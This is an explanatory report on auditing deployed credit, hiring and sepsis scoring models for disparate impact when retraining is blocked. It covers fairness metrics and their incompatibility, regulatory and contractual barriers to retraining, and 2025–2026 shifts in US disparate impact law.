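# Auditing deployed credit and hiring models for disparate impact when they cannot be retrained

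## Scores, cutoffs and unequal outcomes in deployed models

A scoring model is a formula, usually fitted to past cases, that turns what an organisation knows about a person into a number. Lenders use these scores to predict repayment, employers to predict who will suit a job, and hospitals to predict illness. A model is deployed once real decisions depend on its scores. Because groups differ in income, schooling, health and much else, a deployed model can favour one race or sex far more often than another even when neither is an input. In an audit for disparate impact, examiners measure that gap, look for its cause, and judge whether the organisation can justify or reduce it. This is harder when the model is fixed, meaning that the organisation cannot currently change its inputs or parameters.

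### From application to decision

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) describes how a bank turns an applicant's data into a lending decision. X is what the bank knows about the applicant (income, debts, payment history, the size of the loan), and Y = 1 if the applicant would repay. The model estimates the probability of repayment, p(X) = P(Y = 1 | X), and the bank approves everyone whose estimated probability is above a cutoff it has chosen.

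The score does not determine where the cutoff should go. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, use a hypothetical lender that earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. At repayment probability p, the expected gain is 300p − 700(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.7. If the lender lost less on each default, it would set a lower cutoff on the same score.

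In 2010, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development set credit score cutoffs for federally insured mortgages in *Mortgagee Letter 10-29*. Borrowers with scores of 580 or more could get the largest loan the insurance allowed, those with scores from 500 to 579 could borrow up to 90% of the property's value, and those with scores below 500 could not get an insured loan.

In job screening, the score may go to a recruiter first. The plaintiffs in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a class action filed in January 2026, allege that the hiring-software company scores applicants from 0 to 5 for employers. They sued under consumer-report laws, not discrimination law. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the complaint describes an assessment that takes place before any human reviews the application. An employer that reads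 only applications scored 4 or 5 has set a cutoff, even if it has no written rule.

In patient care, the favourable decision is often an alert that brings a clinician to the bedside. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates a score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, across 31,951 hospital stays. With the alert cutoff at 25, the model flagged 62% of the stays in which sepsis occurred and raised six false alerts for every true one. Lowering the cutoff would catch more cases but also raise more false alerts.

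An organisation that wants different outcomes can change the model, the cutoff, or the process around them. A case against the student lender Earnest involved both the model and the process. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that one model variable, the average default rate at an applicant's school, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also objected to a "knockout rule" that automatically denied applications because of immigration status, and to arbitrary loan assessments by staff. Removing the variable would require changing the model, but Earnest could drop the knockout rule and constrain staff judgements without doing so.

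A company can also change a cutoff without rebuilding the score it applies to. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, used to require a credit score of at least 620 for loans that passed through its automated underwriting system. It dropped that minimum from 16 November 2025 and now relies on the system's analysis of risk factors, as the law firm Orrick reported in *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025).

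When the model is fixed, an organisation can still change the cutoff and the process around the model, or adjust the scores after the model produces them. Wattenberg and colleagues say that lenders commonly lack control over the scoring system, and point out that a lender in that position can still choose its thresholds.

### Disparate impact and disparate treatment

In US law, disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means unequal results from a rule that is neutral on its face, which some laws forbid unless the organisation can justify the rule. The law firm Parsons Behle, in *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026), gives the example of a requirement that employees be able to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is unlawful without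 a business necessity. The disparate impact doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991.

Leaving race and sex out of a scoring model's inputs does not remove the gap in outcomes between groups, because other inputs carry much of the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro call these "redundant encodings" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

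Setting separate cutoffs to equalize selection rates between racial groups causes disparate treatment. Suppose a single cutoff of 620 approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, and the lender lowers the cutoff to 590 for the second group only. The selection rates may now match, but if an applicant from each group scores 600, only the one from the second group gets the loan, because of race. Any adjustment that uses the applicant's group at the time of decision carries the same risk. Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions*, a worked example from an open-source fairness toolkit, warns that some fairness interventions may be illegal for this kind of reason.

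In June 2026 the Justice Department said that federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment had pressured employers into racial discrimination. Its Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. An employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* said the opinion significantly shifts the federal position but does not change the statute.

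### Four measures of equal treatment by a score

Researchers have proposed more than twenty statistical definitions of fairness, but audits rely mainly on four. In the notation used here, D = 1 means a favourable decision, Y = 1 means a good outcome (the applicant repays, performs well or benefits), S is the score, and a and b are two groups.

**Demographic parity** means equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | a) = P(D = 1 | b)

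Statistical parity compares groups' selection rates, so it needs no outcome data. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, links its wide adoption in legal and professional frameworks to that convenience. The impact ratio uses the same rates, dividing one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy parity by approving good credit risks in one group and bad ones in the other, as long as the approval rates match. They add that parity rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates.

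**Equal opportunity** means equal selection rates among those who would in fact repay, perform well or benefit:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, b)

**Equalized odds** adds the same requirement for people with the bad outcome:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, b), for y = 1 and y = 0

The formula compares true positive rates when y = 1 and false positive rates when y = 0 (in lending, the share of eventual defaulters who got a loan), and a perfect predictor always satisfies it.

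**Calibration** means that a score corresponds to the same observed outcome rate in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, b), for every score s

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version of calibration, in which 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 must have the predicted outcome. They argue that if a score of 0.7 meant different things for men and women, whoever used the score would have an incentive to treat men and women with equal scores differently. Hurlin and colleagues still consider calibration a weak test, because most machine-learning models are designed to be calibrated.

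Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration all depend on the recorded outcome, Y, which can be a poor measure of what matters. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial health algorithm that used past spending to measure illness. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients for extra care. An auditor who also used spending as Y could have missed the problem.

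### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a lender gives each loan applicant a score of either 0.7 or 0.2. In group A, 60 of 100 applicants score 0.7 and 40 score 0.2. In group B, 20 of 100 score 0.7 and 80 score 0.2. The score is perfectly calibrated because, in both groups, 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 repay, as do 20% of those who score 0.2. If the lender approves everyone who scores 0.7, it approves 60 applicants from group A and 20 from group B.

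| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Approved | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 42 of 50 (84%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Approved, among those who would default | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
| Repay, among those approved | 42 of 60 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Calibration holds, but the other three measures fail. The lender could reach demographic parity by also approving 40 of group B's low scorers at random, but it would then approve about 73% of that group's repayers, compared with 84% in group A, and 54% of its defaulters, compared with 36%. To approve 84% of group B's repayers, the lender would have to approve 56 of the low scorers instead of 40. That would raise group B's selection rate to 76%, above group A's, and give loans to about 73% of its defaulters. Under either change, some group B applicants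 who score 0.2 get loans, but no group A applicants with that score do.

A different score would not help much. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ties the quantities together in one equation. Let p be the base rate (the share of a group with Y = 1), PPV the share of approved people who turn out well, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the share of good cases that the lender turns away:

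FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows directly from the counts in the table, and group A's figures give the expected result, 1 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.84 = 0.36. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they can have the same FPR or the same FNR, but not both. A lender could in principle have both equal opportunity and equal PPV, and the groups' error rates would then differ only in the false positive rate.

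Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding result for scores, without using a cutoff. Their conditions are that scores are calibrated in each group, that good cases have the same average score in both groups, and that bad cases do too. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. A calibrated score averages out to the base rate in each group. So if good cases average m₁ in both groups and bad cases average m₀, each group's base rate p must equal p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's shows that the difference in base rates equals that same difference times (m₁ − m₀). If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must therefore be 1, which means every good case scores 1 and every bad case scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect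 prediction.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) covers the remaining pairs of criteria. When base rates differ, a score with the same distribution in both groups cannot be calibrated, and it can satisfy equalized odds only if it does not predict the outcome. The paper also proves that no finite list of such criteria can certify a model as fair, even when base rates are equal, because some further criterion will always fail if the groups' data differ.

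A dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, prompted much of this work. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When reoffending rates differ that much, a label that means the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups must have unequal error rates.

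An auditor therefore has to choose a measure based on what the decision does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that missed cases matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, false positives for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician compares with a single threshold. Bargh's advice to compare the groups' base rates before relying on demographic parity seems sound for the other measures too.

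### Auditing a model in use

Before launch, developers test a model on past cases and can still change it if the results are poor. An audit of a deployed model covers the actual decisions people received, which reflect the cutoffs in force, knockout rules and staff overrides. These people may differ from those in the development data, and some outcomes are missing because, for example, a lender does not learn whether the applicants it declined would have repaid.

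According to *Augmentation or erosion*, hundreds of US hospitals were running a sepsis model from the health-records company Epic before anyone independent had evaluated it. When outside researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study in two county emergency departments, reports that the model caught 14.7% of cases, counting sepsis within six hours of the alert. Those results were slightly worse than Epic's own published analysis. Clinicians had not noticed the poor performance because they see alerts one patient at a time.

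Auditors need each group's base rate to interpret differences in a model's performance between groups. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the newer Epic model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance closely followed each group's underlying rate of sepsis, with no major departures. Without the base rates, an auditor could easily have read the same differences as a defect in the model.

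Auditors of a vendor's model often have only scores, decisions, outcomes and group membership to work with. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations in which these data are identical. In one, the score draws on race or a proxy for it, while in the other it draws only on something like wealth, which does predict repayment. Auditors can therefore use such data to establish that a gap exists and how big it is, but to find its cause they need to know what the inputs mean.

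An organisation auditing a model it cannot retrain first establishes why retraining is ruled out and which laws make it answerable for unequal outcomes. It then collects decisions and demographic data, calculates the gap, and checks whether chance could explain it. Next, it examines what caused the gap and whether it can be justified. It makes sense to choose an adjustment only after these steps, weighing what tests of such adjustments have found against what the law permits, and then to decide who approves it, who monitors it and when it ends.

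## Why organisations often cannot retrain a model in use

Retraining a model means fitting its parameters again, usually on newer data, and putting the new version into use. The fitting can be quick. Most obstacles come before fitting, when the organisation needs outcome data and access to the model, or afterwards, when someone has to check and approve the new version.

### Validation and sign-off

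Modellers at banks normally cannot replace a credit model until reviewers have validated the new version by examining its design and data and comparing its predictions with real outcomes. McKinsey's *Scaling analytics across financial services* describes a 2022 survey of 27 North American banks in which bringing a model into use could take 15 to 18 months. Reviewers must also divide their time between the retrained model and others. Banks surveyed by RMA, an association for bank risk managers, had an average of 175 models each, and 69% of respondents named cost as the main obstacle to expanding validation. Risk.net's 2026 study of 44 banks, reported alongside *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, found that model risk teams were taking on more AI work without more resources.

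On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that had shaped this process since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, with a cover letter titled *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation joined them in issuing it.

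The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no enforceable standards. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The equivalent figure in the old guidance was $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance covers conventional statistical models and most machine learning, but excludes generative and agentic AI.

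Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need may justify using it before validation is complete, provided the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds controls such as closer monitoring. They also say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, whatever the reviewers' place in the organisation. Orrick suggests that banks reconsider policies built around fixed validation cycles and structural independence. If a US bank now takes 18 months to approve a retrained model, its own policies and staffing cause more of the delay than this guidance does.

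The agencies list overlays, adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment as responses to a model that no longer performs as expected. An overlay is a documented adjustment to a model's output, such as cutting every estimated repayment probability by two percentage points during a recession. Recalibration usually changes the outcome rate each score stands for but keeps applicants in the same order. Redevelopment means rebuilding the model. A bank can therefore follow the guidance without retraining.

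A disparity alone may not trigger any of these responses, because the agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A credit model can predict repayment accurately and still approve one group at a third of another's rate. The bank would then find no reason to act in the model's performance reports, and would have to examine the gap because of discrimination law or on its own initiative. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, which included an appendix on compliance issues.

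A bank that chooses an overlay should still expect review. The agencies want objective experts to challenge a model throughout its life, including during monitoring, when banks usually add overlays. They say analysis of actual outcomes can support an overlay on a vendor model. If a bank customises a vendor's model, they consider it sound practice to document, justify and evaluate the adjustments as part of validation. Reviewers have much less to examine in an overlay than in a new model, but they still need evidence that the overlay works.

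A cutoff rule, by contrast, may fall outside the guidance. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. They exclude deterministic rules whose design and use involve no such theory. "Decline every applicant who scores below 620" is a deterministic rule, so a bank could argue that moving the cutoff to 600 does not change a model. The argument is weaker if analysts derived the cutoff from estimated default rates, because the rule then rests on statistical theory.

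Orrick expects the narrower definition to let banks remove simple rule-based systems from their model inventories. Most banks had been including more than the definition now requires. In a 2026 survey by ProSight, a banking association, 81% of institutions kept cybersecurity models and non-model tools in the inventory, and 72% validated them at least most of the time (*Professionals Assess Practice Under SR 11-7, Durable Themes for SR 26-2*). ProSight ran the survey before the new guidance came out (*The Model Risk Questions Senior Leaders Should Be Asking*). A bank that drops its rule-based cutoffs from the inventory could lose the routine review that would have caught a disparity.

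European banks need a regulator's permission for some changes to the models they use to calculate capital, the funds a bank holds against losses. EU law also requires the ratings from these models to play an essential role in credit approval, so retraining one can affect who gets a loan. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) must approve material changes, and banks used to run the old and new models in parallel while they waited. In March it announced that, from 1 October 2026, banks could adopt most material changes to credit risk models shortly after submitting a complete application, if their internal control function confirmed compliance. It kept the slower procedure for sensitive cases.

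British banks have also reported long waits for approval of capital models. In UK Finance's *Boosting regulatory efficiency over Internal Ratings Based (IRB) models* (2026), Vivian Lagan of the accountancy firm Grant Thornton describes a small survey in which 78% of firms said approval took more than 18 months. The UK regulator introduced a faster process for applications made from January 2026.

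### Models that belong to a vendor

A customer that licenses a model usually has no right to retrain it. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) notes that when colleges buy software to identify struggling students, the vendor's contract generally prohibits them from accessing or changing the model. An employer that buys applicant scores may face similar terms.

US bank regulators recognise that a bank may never see the code, training data or method behind a vendor's model. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and performance, have it validated, and compare its predictions with outcomes. The bank can make that comparison with its own records, so it can find that the model works badly for its applicants and still be unable to fix it.

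A vendor may have less reason than the lender to repair a model. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) notes that fair lending rules cover institutions that provide credit directly but not vendors of credit scores. A lender may therefore have to answer for a disparity that comes from a vendor's model. Vendors that sell the same score to many clients also have a commercial reason to refuse, since a change for one client would alter decisions at all the others.

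The customer can ask for a new version, negotiate at contract renewal, or switch to another model. Renewal is a good time to demand results by group and the right to test alternative versions, because the vendor then risks losing the sale. Switching takes longer, since the customer has to validate the replacement and adapt its processes to it.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Developers can train a model only on cases whose outcomes they know. Suppose a lender classes a loan as bad if the borrower falls 90 days behind within two years. In December 2026, it has complete outcomes only for loans made by December 2024. If the new model then takes 15 to 18 months to deploy, the newest loans in its training data will be more than three years old at launch.

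The lender could shorten the wait by predicting an earlier event, such as a missed payment in the first six months, but the gap between groups might be larger or smaller for missed payments than for defaults. Employers face a similar choice between waiting for performance reviews and using early signs such as training results. A small employer may also hire too few people in a year to fit a model. Hospitals can have a shorter wait, because they usually know by the end of a stay whether the patient developed sepsis.

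Because of label delay, the wait for these outcomes, an auditor may also find a disparity long before anyone can retrain the model. The lender can compare approval rates once it has decided enough applications, but it has to wait two years to check equal opportunity or calibration for the same applicants.

Organisations never observe outcomes for the applicants they reject. The lender in the earlier two-score example would have only 80 loans to retrain on, 60 from group A and 20 from group B. Sixteen of the 80 group B applicants it declined would have repaid, but the lender cannot tell from its own records which ones or how many.

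Analysts can estimate the missing repayment outcomes of rejected applicants from the outcomes of similar approved applicants, a practice known as reject inference. The estimates are least reliable for people unlike anyone the lender approved. Credit bureau records may help by showing whether some rejected applicants repaid other lenders.

The lender could also approve some low scorers at random and see who repays. With the $300 gain and $700 loss used earlier, an applicant with a 0.2 probability of repaying costs the lender $500 on average (0.2 × 300 − 0.8 × 700 = −500). Two hundred such loans would cost about $100,000, and the lender would still have to wait two years for the results.

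### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders must be able to explain why a new model rejects an applicant. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that declines an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under the Act's implementing regulation, failure to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason.

Lenders connect a model's inputs to reasons for refusal that an applicant can understand, such as high balances on existing cards. Retraining can change which inputs drive a refusal, so staff have to check those connections again. This is harder for complex models, in which the effect of one input may depend on several others. Checking adds to the cost of retraining, but the law does not prevent it. A lender that adjusts scores after the model produces them also has to explain any refusals the adjustment causes.

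### Change control for medical software

Medical device manufacturers must generally apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining an AI model can be such a change. The agency's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. It describes how manufacturers can get certain changes authorised in advance.

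A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan as part of an application to market the device. Once it has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's December 2024 guidance lists retraining on new data from the device's intended patients as an example of a suitable change. Some changes for use in a specific subpopulation may also qualify, so a manufacturer could use a plan to improve performance for a group that the device serves badly.

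Significant changes outside the plan are likely to need a new application. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines. A hospital that finds a disparity in a device cannot use the plan to correct it, because the plan authorises only changes by the manufacturer.

Few manufacturers had such plans when the FDA began to promote them. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. The median review that year took 162 days, but that figure includes applications for entirely new devices, so it is only a rough guide to how long a manufacturer would wait for approval of a retrained model.

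The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, have retrained it under their plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers also checked that it was not inferior to the old version for subgroups of patients. This check protects each subgroup from a loss of performance, but a retrained model could pass and leave an existing gap between subgroups unchanged.

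In the European Union, updating a model in a medical device may count as a significant change and require a new conformity assessment, the check a device must pass before sale. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to leave the model unchanged once the device is on the market. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed change control plans for medical devices. These would cover only changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, so they may not cover an update to correct a disparity that emerges later in use.

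### How firm the obstacles are

Retraining is seldom impossible for everyone involved. The obstacles differ in who can remove them and at what cost.

| Obstacle | How firm it is | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Significant US device change outside a plan | Forbidden until the FDA authorises it | A new application |
| Material change to an EU bank's capital model | Forbidden without ECB permission | A complete application |
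| Vendor contract | Usually forbidden to the customer, open to the vendor | Negotiation or a new vendor |
| Outcomes not yet known | Slow | Time, or an earlier outcome to predict |
| Outcomes of rejected applicants | Expensive | Approving some of them, or outside data |
| Validation at a US bank | Slow and expensive | More reviewers or a higher priority |
| Reasons for refusal | Inconvenient, harder for complex models | New explanations and tests |

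Lenders retrain models when they think they have a good enough reason. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors involved in US fair lending programmes. One participant said that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it to correct for drift, yet refuse to accept the same loss of performance to reduce a disparity. The participant described modellers who would reject an alternative model because it scored 0.49, compared with 0.50 for the existing model, on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from repayers.

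Someone outside the fair lending team often makes the final decision. An engineer told the researchers that an executive could decide a fairer model was not worth its cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. In such a firm, "we cannot retrain" may mean that an executive chose not to. An auditor can test the claim by asking when the firm last changed the model, what prompted the change and how long it took.

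Some of the difficulty comes from how lenders divide the work. Many keep race and sex data away from the people who build models, to avoid any suggestion of disparate treatment. A separate team tests for disparities, and at some firms the builders cannot see its results. One engineer said that modellers would be told to change a model without knowing how to fix it. Some firms have begun to let a designated part of the modelling team do the testing. These accounts come from interviews that included nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators and took place before recent changes in federal policy, so they show that these practices exist but not how common they are now.

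### Whether retraining would narrow the gap

An organisation that overcomes all these obstacles may still have the same disparity. Suppose the lender with two possible scores learns the outcomes of all 200 applicants and refits its model on the same inputs. It finds the same repayment rate at each score as before, so neither the scores nor the gap in approvals changes.

Better inputs could raise the impact ratio. If the lender could use them to identify every applicant who would repay, it would approve 50 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the ratio would rise from 0.33 to 0.60. The remaining gap would reflect the groups' different repayment rates.

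Retraining on newer data helps more when the gap comes from drift, such as when a score that once predicted repayment equally well for both groups has become less accurate for one. It helps much less when the recorded outcome is itself biased, as when health spending was used to measure illness, because the new model learns the same bias.

Whether retraining reduces disparity also depends on how it is done. Most lenders in the study by Black and colleagues relied on "drop-one" analysis, removing one input at a time, retraining the model and checking how the disparity changes. One engineer called it an old-school method that no longer works. The redundant encodings described earlier are a likely reason, since other inputs can stand in for the one removed.

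A few lenders went further and trained thousands of candidate models with different design choices, then picked the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the target. This can succeed where a simple refit fails, because models with nearly the same accuracy can approve different people. The search requires control over training, so a lender using a vendor's model would have to persuade the vendor to run it.

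## Which laws still make unequal outcomes a liability

An organisation remains responsible for decisions it makes with a model it cannot retrain. In the United States, whether it is liable for an unintended disparity depends on the kind of decision and the state. Federal agencies largely stopped pursuing such disparities during 2025 and 2026. But Congress has not changed the underlying statutes, and applicants and state officials can still enforce many of them.

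### The three-step test in employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and covers most employers with at least 15 employees. Its test for disparate impact has three steps, and *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion issued by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel on 9 June 2026, describes how they work in court.

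A plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the cannery jobs went mostly to non-white workers and the other jobs mostly to white workers. The Supreme Court held that they also had to identify the practice responsible. In automated hiring, that practice could be a score, a cutoff or a knockout question. If the parts of a process cannot be separated for analysis, Title VII lets the plaintiff challenge the whole process as one practice, which helps applicants who cannot inspect a vendor's model.

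The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". *Wards Cove* had required the plaintiff to prove that a practice was unjustified, but Congress moved that burden to the employer in 1991. Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity", so the parties often argue about how strong the employer's evidence must be.

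If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The Office of Legal Counsel says the alternative must be "equally effective", a phrase it adds in brackets when quoting the statute. Read strictly, that phrase would let an employer reject an alternative that predicts job performance even slightly worse.

Suppose an employer interviews only applicants who score 4 or 5. This lets through 50% of men and 30% of women, for an impact ratio of 0.6. A woman who scored 3 could challenge the cutoff. The employer might answer with records showing that people hired with a 4 or 5 do the job better than those hired with a 3. She could still win by showing that the employer would find equally good staff, and more women, if it also interviewed applicants who scored 3 and passed a short work test.

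An employer that loses a disparate impact case may have to change the practice and pay lost wages. Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, so each plaintiff usually recovers less in a disparate impact case.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, explain how to apply the statute. They treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by gathering evidence that the procedure relates to the job. They are also the source of the four-fifths rule.

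### The federal retreat

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. It set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing that liability. Agencies have since changed their rules and guidance on credit, employment, housing and federally funded programmes.

In credit, the main law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers consumer and business lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Since 1977, that regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" taken from employment cases to apply to lenders. The CFPB removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement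 Standards* explains that a neutral criterion now breaches the regulation only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy in order to favour or disadvantage a protected group. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which direct loans to disadvantaged groups.

The Justice Department backed the CFPB's reading on 12 June, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). The opinion uses a test from *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 Supreme Court case about housing. A discrimination law covers disparate impact under this test if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. Title VII forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a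 home. ECOA has no similar phrase and forbids lenders to "discriminate against" an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics.

The opinion of 9 June went further, because Title VII refers to disparate impact by name. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted that the liability exists but argued that the Constitution requires a much narrower version, aimed at practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination. On this view, an employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related. A plaintiff would need specific evidence that the practice caused the disparity, even when first filing the complaint, and that an equally effective alternative exists.

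The Office of Legal Counsel's main reason is the pressure on employers, which it illustrates with a case from New Haven, Connecticut. The city's fire department used an exam to choose firefighters for promotion, and white firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose such a suit. The Office infers that employers feel this pressure even when they face no real liability.

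The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and shares responsibility for ECOA, followed on 7 August, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. In the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, the commissioners say they will no longer pursue disparate impact in any context. They say that nearly every policy affects some groups differently, which gives enforcers too much discretion over whom to pursue, and they call the four-fifths rule a suspect method. The FTC still intends to bring cases of intentional discrimination in lending. It also agreed to loosen compliance obligations it had imposed on car dealers in earlier cases.

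The Uniform Guidelines may be repealed next. The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis expects the change to have limited practical impact on private employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, listed repeal of the guidelines on its regulatory agenda, which the National Law Review described as a statement of intent that changes no existing law. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the proposed repeal to the White House for review. A repeal is not final until the EEOC completes that process and publishes it, and the three-step test would survive because it is in the statute.

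Other federal changes affect the evidence and rules available to auditors. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its disparate impact regulations. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring workforce reports, including the EEO-1 report that many private employers file. According to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*, the OCC has also taken steps against disparate impact liability.

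### How well the agencies' arguments hold up

On 1 July, a group of former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, called the June opinion on Title VII "legally flawed". According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they point out that since 1964 the statute has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, wording that refers to effects rather than motives. They also object that the Justice Department relied on a separate opinion by Justice Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. The majority in that case had already addressed the conflict between disparate treatment and disparate impact by requiring a strong basis in evidence.

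The former officials seem right about the burden of proof. Congress requires employers to demonstrate that a practice is job-related, and a presumption in employers' favour would largely undo that requirement. Their reply is less decisive on the constitutional question, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions violate equal protection. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, a recent decision on race in drawing congressional districts, in support of its position. The former officials answer that a case about the intentional use of race in redistricting has little bearing on employers' selection tests.

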